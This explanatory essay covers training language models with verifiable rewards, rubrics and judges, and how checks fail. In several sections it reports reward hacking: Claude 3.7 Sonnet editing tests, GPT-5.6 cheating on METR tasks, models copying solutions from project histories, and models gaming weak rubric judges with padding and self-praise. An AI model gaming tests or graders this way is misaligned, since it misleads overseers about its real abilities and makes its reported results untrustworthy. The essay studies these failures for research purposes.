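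What the starting model knows can matter even between models of the same size. Agashe and colleagues gave two 3-billion-parameter models the same ordinary GRPO training on five kinds of puzzle, with a separate run for each kind. The table shows the share of new puzzles each model solved before and after training.

| Puzzle | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
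| Spell a word backwards | 4.3% | 51.0% | 20.0% | 95.7% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 1.3% | 53.3% | 8.7% | 80.0% |
| Combine four numbers to make 24 | 4.3% | 48.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% |
| Find the rule behind a row of numbers | 4.7% | 26.0% | 2.3% | 17.0% |
| Rearrange a grid of numbers | 1.3% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 3.3% |

In every row, the model that started ahead also finished ahead, often by a much wider margin. Both models had a perfect verifier and an unlimited supply of puzzles, yet neither exceeded 6% at rearranging grids. A field can therefore remain difficult even when answers are easy to check, if the starting model has too little relevant ability.

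## What makes a task checkable, and what checks cost to build

Many researchers think a good check is the best predictor of progress, though the grid puzzles show that it doesn't guarantee it. The AI researcher Jason Wei wrote the best-known version of this view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

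### Five properties of a good check

Checking is often much less work than solving. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. Engineers need years to build a large website, but anyone can open it and see whether it works. For some tasks, checking is as much work as solving, or more. Checking somebody else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

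Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Agreed truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded quality: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

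AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeated guessing and checking, works on problems that have all five properties. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. The size of the outer hexagon gives every valid arrangement a score, so the system can detect small improvements and build on them. The skill doesn't need to transfer to other problems, because the aim is to solve this one. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

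His evidence for the law as a whole is that most benchmarks proposed in AI have been easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But he points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely build benchmarks that are hard to check, the record can't show that AI does worse on them. The law is also hard to refute. When AI fails a checkable task, such as rearranging grids, a defender can always reply that the task wasn't yet possible for that model to solve.

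Wei's argument about the mechanism is more convincing. When checks are fast and accurate, a model can make many updates, and each one carries a lot of signal.

### Six tasks compared

Few tasks outside games and puzzles have all five properties. The table gives rough judgments for six tasks.

| Task | Agreement on success | Time per check | Many checks at once | Match with real quality | Degrees of success |
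|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum | Full | Under a second | Yes | Exact | None |
| A software fix | Broad | Seconds to hours | Yes | As good as the tests | Share of tests passed |
| A proof in Lean | Full | Usually seconds or minutes | Yes | Nearly exact | Few |
| A robot's grasp | Full | Seconds, plus time to reset | One per robot | Close | How long the grip holds |
| Medical advice | Partial | Minutes for a doctor, months for the outcome | Only if a model does the grading | Loose | Number of criteria met |
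| A research idea | Often only in hindsight | Months to decades | Hardly | Very loose | Few |

How checkable a task is depends partly on what people have already built for it. Wei gives the addition of two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task that takes as long to check as to do. That is true for a person with a pencil, but a computer can do the addition almost instantly. Similarly, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading it. Somebody has to write the key or the tests once, but every later check takes little effort.

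This kind of preparation has limits. Wei notes that a list of famous players would help a grader check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but the grader would still have to look up anyone who wasn't on it. Software tests have a similar limit. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) counts programming among the tasks that are easy to verify, because a computer can run the code, but says that tests written by a model can verify a larger system only "to an extent".

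Medical advice is hard to check because two good doctors may recommend different things to the same patient, and because the patient's recovery depends on much besides the advice. For HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write down what a good response should contain, so that a model could grade answers against those criteria. This measures answers against expert opinion, which is faster to get than patient outcomes but can be wrong.

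Research ideas are even harder to check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, describes a common argument that even peer review often can't show how important an idea will be, so its importance becomes clear only over time, through its effects in the real world. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a large population.

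Medicine and research fall short for different reasons. Another LessWrong post, *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, objects to grouping such tasks together, which it compares to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader commented that tasks that are merely expensive to verify will probably be automated much sooner than the others. That seems right for a task like the diet, where everyone could agree on a trial and the obstacle is its length and cost. Money helps less where the experts disagree about what a good answer is. Yang leaves poems and paintings out of the analysis because judgments of them rest on social norms and feelings.

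### A clear test with a slow trial

It is easy to judge whether a robot has picked up a cup, but each attempt takes time. Willison quotes a passage by Karpathy that lists three conditions for practice, and grasping a cup meets only the last, an automatic reward. It fails the other two because somebody or something has to put the cup back before each new attempt, and the robot can't make many attempts quickly.

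Suppose a robot needs 30 seconds for each attempt, including the reset. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. One robot would need five years of continuous work to make as many, and a hundred robots would need 18 days. If each software test takes one second, a thousand ordinary computers can run 5.3 million tests in an hour and a half. A developer can also copy a program onto another computer for almost nothing, while every extra robot costs money and eventually breaks.

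A simulated robot can practise faster than a physical one, but the simulation then becomes part of the check. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but found a software glitch that let it slide along without taking a step.

TheSequence, a newsletter, argues that being able to verify results is only one of several things that make a field suitable for AI. Mathematics, code and board games do well on all of them, while robotics does well on only one or two. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel notes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to perform complex, open-ended tasks. People face slow trials too, so slow trials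 alone don't explain the difference. They matter so much for AI because it needs so many trials.

Long computer tasks can also slow training, because each update has to wait for results. Patel and AJ point out that tasks in which a model operates a computer often last several hours. Extra machines let a developer run more attempts at once, but they don't shorten this wait. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, and if each had to wait three hours, the run would take more than three and a half years. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, or use fewer, larger steps, but training on long tasks is still much slower than on short ones.

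### How an environment is built

To train on a task, a developer has to package it as an environment, which consists of a starting situation, the tools the model may use and a verifier. SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks released in 2023, shows how this works for a software fix. Its makers took problems that programmers had reported and later fixed in 12 open-source projects written in Python, then prepared each one as follows:

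1. They restored the project's code to its state just before the fix.
2. They collected tests that failed on the old code and passed after the fix.
3. They added regression tests, which passed both before and after and so showed whether a change had broken something else.
4. They gave the model the report and the old code but not the tests, and counted the task as solved only if every test passed.

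SWE-bench is a benchmark, but developers can also train models on its tasks by using the test results as a reward. The tasks took little extra work to make because programmers had already written the reports, the fixes and many of the tests for their own work. Few other professions keep such complete records.

The software around a task also takes work to build. Patel and AJ explain that an environment has to respond quickly, run many attempts at once and recover from crashes without losing the results. It must also stop a model from breaking out or using up the machine's memory. The environment usually runs on ordinary processors, while the model runs on expensive AI chips that may sit idle if the environment is slow. On tasks that use real websites, the model also runs into barriers meant to block automated visitors.

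Where no records exist, developers pay specialists to create the tasks. According to Patel and AJ, AI companies recruit people with doctorates in science and engineering to write difficult questions, answers and rubrics (lists of criteria that a model uses to grade responses). Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake find and manage these people. Dwarkesh Patel describes job advertisements from Mercor and a similar firm, Surge. One is for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and others are for lawyers to write realistic securities filings or consultants to write exemplary market research.

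Even a small set of tasks can take a great deal of this work. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers in one stage of reinforcement learning for its Qwen model. Patel and AJ point out that the questions had to be new to the model, spread across many subjects and as hard as the model could handle. Finding them meant generating and testing many more. A later stage covered more than 20 fields, and Alibaba didn't disclose how many tasks that took. Patel and AJ expect developers to eventually train on hundreds of specialised fields.

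### Who pays, and whether it is expensive

Public figures for spending are rough. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the firms supplying expert data and environments take in billions of dollars a year, and he expects that to reach tens of billions soon. In September 2025, TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, but the sum would be about twice the computing cost that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for a current frontier training run.

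Dwarkesh Patel argues that this specially made data, along with the computing power used to develop it, is the main cause of recent progress. He counts successful attempts from reinforcement learning as part of this data. He cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed models by only about four months. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but they can't copy its training tricks or design details that way. He reasons that catching up would take longer if the tricks mattered most.

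This doesn't follow as neatly as he suggests. A model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its size, design and training. A competitor who trains on those answers benefits from all of these without knowing how the model was made. Developers also publish some of their methods, as DeepSeek did with R1. The short gap shows that leaders find it hard to keep their advantages, but not where those advantages came from.

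Dwarkesh Patel points out that people use one trained model in billions of sessions, which is also the best reply to worries about cost. Suppose 300 specialists, each paid $100 an hour, spend a month preparing tasks for one skill, for a total of about $4.8 million. If people use the skill a billion times, the data costs half a cent per use. At the same price, 500 skills would cost $2.4 billion, which a company with billions of users could afford.

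The same calculation looks much worse for a rare skill. If people use the skill 10,000 times, the data costs $480 per use, and a human specialist may be cheaper. The expense also recurs, because a model learns little from tasks it has mastered and the developer has to buy harder ones. Dwarkesh Patel accepts that some jobs, including software engineering, involve problems every day that are far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. The cost of checks is therefore unlikely to stop progress on common tasks, but it may leave many uncommon ones without good training data.

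### Good solutions that fail the test

Software checks have proved unreliable even after careful review, although software is supposed to be one of the easy cases. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three to each problem. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to report progress.

OpenAI later audited 138 of those 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the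 tests checked extra features that the description left out. The description of one mathematical task mentioned a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that its model found difficult. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, which is still enough to distort comparisons between the best models. The highest score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty problems could account for most of the remaining failures. This kind of audit also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because a model that consistently passes them appears to have solved the problem.

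Some models passed tests that should have been almost impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes. OpenAI probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which had evidently been in their training data.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. A review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The LessWrong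 post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, by a programmer who independently checked the entire set, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required the exact names the original programmers had chosen.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes about 587 tasks. If 531 tasks are sound, the higher of the two counts, the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, but the first review found only about 30 of these. The model must therefore have passed some tasks with hidden or misleading requirements, either by guessing the requirements or by having seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because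 some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

These are tests of finished models, but developers can make training tasks from the same material and probably scrutinise each one less. In training, a faulty check affects what the model learns as well as its score. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and four are correct, but only one of those uses the function name the tests require. Under GRPO, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65. The other three correct attempts have −0.38, the same as the four wrong ones, so the update makes three correct solutions less likely.

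### Bad solutions that pass

Models also learn to exploit checks that let bad work through. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests it was supposed to pass. In both cases, the designers had not anticipated the shortcut that the model learned.

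A loophole in a test does more damage on harder tasks, which are the ones strong models need. Suppose a model solves a task on 1% of its attempts and passes the test through a loophole on another 5%. Five of every six rewards then go to attempts that didn't solve the task. If the model solved the task on 60% of its attempts, the same loophole would account for only one reward in 13.

Developers can reduce reward hacking. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic cut it significantly in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and closer monitoring. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

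METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon, meaning how long a person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6's horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

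Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating didn't help much, because it removed the results for several of the longest tasks. R&D World gives the resulting estimate as 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, and quotes METR as saying that it considered none of the figures robust. The lowest figure may be unfair to the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated, and the highest treats fooling a test as doing the work. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, because METR had received confidential information.)

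### Models that write their own tasks

If specialists are expensive, a developer can have a model write the tasks as well as attempt them. AlphaProof practised on model-written variants of a problem it couldn't solve, but people had still set the original problem.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model without human-written tasks. The model invents a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce that output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. Running the code checks the answers, so nobody has to write an answer key.

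The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that solve the task, but tasks it always or never solves earn nothing. A task solved on a quarter of attempts earns 0.75, and one solved on 90% earns 0.1. As the model improves, it has to propose harder tasks to keep earning the same reward.

This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model by 10.2 points across tests of code and mathematics. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Mathematics scores rose even though this training used only code, which is some evidence that skill transfers from code to mathematics. But the earlier doubts about Qwen models and better-formatted answers also apply to these results.

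*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies a similar idea to real software. A model plants a bug in a working program and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. The same model then tries to repair the program, using the original tests as a description of what the code should do. Success rates rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, larger gains than from training on human-written problem reports and tests. Both benchmarks contain many faulty tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The method also needs working programs written by people, and a bug planted by a model may differ from the mistakes programmers make.

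Both methods require a computer that can run the task and return the right result. A model could invent patients as easily as programs, but no computer can simulate a patient well enough to find out which treatment works.

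## Rewards for tasks without an automatic check

When developers can't grade a task with a program, they can still reward a model by comparing its work with an existing answer, grading it against a list of criteria, or relying on an overall judgment from people or another model. All of these methods can provide a learning signal in fields such as medicine and law. But none is as reliable as a proof checker, and long training tends to expose their weaknesses.

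### Reasoning that leads to a known answer

A textbook question in chemistry or law often comes with an answer, but a program may not recognise a correct answer that is worded differently. If the reference answer is "the contract is void" and the model writes "the agreement has no legal effect", a simple text comparison marks it wrong. A second model could compare the two answers, but it would take up memory and computing power, and the first model could learn to exploit its mistakes.

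Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, avoid the comparison altogether. With their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning, and the training software then puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability the model gives to the reference answer at that point:

R = π(y* | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning and y* is the reference answer. If one line of reasoning makes the reference answer 60% likely and another makes it 10% likely, the first receives six times the reward.

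When only one wording of the answer is correct, this reward equals the average score the model would get on a pass-or-fail check if it answered many times after the same reasoning. VeriFree computes that average in a single calculation, so the signal is less noisy. The reward can also differ between attempts that would all fail the check, a case in which ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal.

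Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions from many subjects. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. The same model reached 65.9% when a second model served as the verifier. They used only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long answers.

Longer answers are harder because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and one unexpected synonym can ruin it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the average instead. Suppose an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger, but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so the model earns nothing for reasoning that didn't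 help:

R = average probability with reasoning − average probability without reasoning

A negative result counts as zero. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average on seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%, slightly above the 52.6% reached with rule-based checks and the 52.0% reached with a specialised verifier model. The method can also be used where nobody has written rules for checking answers.

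Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, apply the idea to whole mathematical proofs. If a proof has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 80%, the whole proof has a probability of about 4 × 10^−20, which is too small to be a useful reward. Its logarithm is −44.6, and it would rise to −32.5 if the probability of each token rose to 85%. Their method, JEPO, therefore maximises the average logarithm:

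J = average over z of log π(y* | x, z)

This rewards useful reasoning and also trains the model directly to produce the reference answer.

On competition problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with an automatic check. On proofs, a model trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to the reference proofs for new problems than a model given ordinary training on written proofs. This is weak evidence that the model became better at proving things, because the researchers didn't grade any proofs it wrote, and a good proof need not resemble the reference. In another of their experiments, reinforcement learning with an automatic check improved accuracy without making the reference answers more probable.

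Zhou and colleagues also object that JEPO trains a model to give the reference answer even after bad reasoning. If the reasoning leads to 7 apples but the reference answer is 6, JEPO still trains the model to write 6. VeriFree gives such cases little weight because the model is unlikely to answer 6 after that reasoning.

These methods could use the many exam questions whose answers a program can't check by matching. They suit essays and treatment plans less well, because each can have many good versions, and rewarding resemblance to one good version penalises the others.

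### Grading against criteria

A rubric can accept many different good answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics like those in HealthBench to train models as well as to test them. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if a model judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets the first and third. Its reward is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits the second criterion as well, the reward rises to 1.0, the same as for a perfect response.

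Like a faulty software test, such a mistake makes GRPO favour one response over others that are just as good. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over many tasks, but mistakes that a model can cause repeatedly, for example by using a certain phrase, are dangerous.

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical questions and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, based on a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting acidosis too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric's criteria include applying the formula, recommending the lower dose, explaining the reason and using the patient's data. The score is a weighted sum of these criteria. With the weights used in training, a dangerous response that recommended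 all 780 could still earn about a third of the marks by getting the formula and the patient's data right, though a safe answer would score much higher.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubrics with a simpler method in which the judge gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than the simpler method on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

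A separate experiment helps to show where the gains come from:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score from the judge | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

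Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the judge's score by about 8 points, and using both added about 4 more. The model's rubrics were about as useful as human-written ones, but only when it had a reference answer. Some human expertise was therefore still necessary, though writing one good answer may take less time than writing a full rubric.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models on HealthBench in the main comparison, so part of the 31% gain may reflect its grading biases. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so the smaller gain there doesn't have this problem.

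Rubrics can also help in fields that already have automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is correct. It also cites a study in which combining automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

### Without a reference answer or a rubric

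When developers have neither, they can fall back on human raters. The reward model that learns from the raters' choices usually scores responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which one a rater will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, for example, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 88%.

This approach needs many comparisons, and Gunjal and colleagues point out that reward models tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that training against a reward model for too long makes responses score worse on a more reliable one. DeepSeek limited R1's training against reward models to 400 steps for a similar reason.

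A model can judge answers in place of human raters, but the judge's plain overall score was the weakest reward in Gunjal and colleagues' table. Tang and colleagues chose not to train on a judge's scores, partly because judges can be unreliable on long or specialised answers.

A model's own answers can also provide a signal. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, and the reward goes to the attempts that reach the most common answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, compared this with other rewards by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on past AIME problems:

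| Reward | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 64.5% |
| Matching the answer key | 71.7% |
| Matching the majority answer | 71.1% |
| Giving consistent answers | 71.5% |
| Well-organised reasoning | 72.2% |

The last reward, the researchers' own method, groups similar reasoning steps together and favors a compact pattern of moves between the groups. It ignores the answer, yet it did as well as the answer key. This suggests that most of the gain came from drawing out abilities the model already had, as in the experiments with random rewards that Du and colleagues cite. The comparison therefore doesn't show that majority voting could replace an answer key when a model has to learn something new.

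Majority voting also strengthens a wrong answer if that answer is the most common one, and it can't be used for essays, because no two are the same. The reward for well-organised reasoning doesn't need matching answers, but well-organised reasoning can still end in bad advice. Wang, Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 30% from this reward on WildBench, a test of open-ended requests.

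### Training with a weak judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the gain from rubrics is real. The team, which includes Gunjal, works at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its responses. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses, but its grades were not used in training.

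Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They cautiously counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
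| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

A judge can be right about most criteria and still be wrong about most new credits. Suppose a model learns to meet four more of 100 criteria and the judge wrongly credits it with another six. Then 60% of the new credits are wrong, even if the judge is right about the other 94 criteria. Some wrong credits may also be noise, because a judge can reject a borderline response at one checkpoint and accept a similar one at the next. The rise in the share of new credits that are wrong under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than its level.

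Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge on models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. In both, the wrong share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The medical models' HealthBench scores show that this harmed their answers. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. Under the strong judge, the score had reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended.

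The researchers sorted more than 53,000 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted something too general or merely related, such as a mention of the right topic instead of the specific claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

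Natural mistakes like these are hard to trace to one cause, so Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately introduced known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rubrics, and in some runs added a bonus for an irrelevant feature. Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When self-praise in a response earned a bonus, the score instead fell from 42.8 to 36.1.

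In two of the eight combinations of bonus and dataset, no reward hacking appeared during the run. In the others, it tended to appear sooner when the irrelevant feature often occurred in good answers early in training. Some flaws in a judge are therefore hard to spot, because the feature looks like a sign of quality at first.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare the medical model trained under the strong judge with the same model before training. The panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

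The panel also rated the responses on seven-point scales without the rubric. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The science model trained under the strong judge had the highest win rate in the comparisons without a rubric, at only 37.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of criteria rubrics usually include. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or making true claims. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for required content, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for faults and accuracy. Responses became longer and made more claims,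 including more false ones.

HealthBench itself grades responses with rubrics, and about three quarters of the weight goes to things a response should contain. A model can therefore raise its score by writing longer answers that cover more points, even if a reader would find them worse. The HealthBench gains reported by Gunjal and colleagues and by Wang, Hao and colleagues may reflect this effect.

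The panel's judgments without a rubric aren't proof either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with human experts on individual criteria, which doesn't show that doctors would share its overall preferences. In medicine, a long answer that mentions a rare danger may be better than a short one that omits it. But the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss. The researchers also trained only one model in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

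### How much the remedies recover

The most direct remedy is a stronger judge. It reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a judge has to grade every response in training, and the stronger judge in a later Scale AI study cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

Stopping training early is cheaper, but the developer has to know when to stop. The training judge's scores can't be used to decide this, because under the weak judge they kept rising after the panel's scores had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no other judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric, then compare how probable those answers are under the model with and without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak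 in the panel's scores.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make the rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. They score all responses to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair.

Suppose one response leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 2 points on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both have an average lead of 3 points, but the first response loses its whole lead half the time and the second only an eighth of the time. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than an answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

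They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the trained model on separate questions. The late scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late score | Science, best score | Science, late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
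| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best scores, but it slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out, so dropout prevented about a quarter of the loss. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have kept the score at 67.5%, ten points higher than the late score with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when the score has peaked.

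Leaving out too many criteria lowers performance. When 60% were left out, the late score in medicine was half a point lower than with the full rubric. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses, did worse than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once.

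Dropout can't add a criterion the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins, and developers could combine its approach with dropout. They can also add criteria that penalise faults such as padding or self-praise, but somebody has to notice each fault first.

### Whether judges improve fast enough

Model judges have improved quickly. GPT-4o-mini, released by OpenAI in 2024, disagreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, released about a year later, disagreed on 8% in both subjects. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B disagreed on less than 10%, so a model no longer has to be very large to be an adequate judge. Wrong credits in training fell more sharply than the disagreement rates, by a factor of about seven.

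A judge doesn't always have to be as capable as the model it grades. Checking whether an answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents takes much less medical knowledge than working out the dose. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better of two responses, and helped the smallest judges most. Jason Wei has described this asymmetry between solving and checking, but with a rubric, someone with the necessary knowledge has to write the criteria first.

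There are two reasons for doubt. First, the strong judge in these experiments was far more capable than the model in training, whereas the developer of the strongest model has to use a judge of about the same ability. Second, the models were small by current standards, even at 32 billion parameters, though it is mildly reassuring that Mahmoud and colleagues' larger models exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one did.

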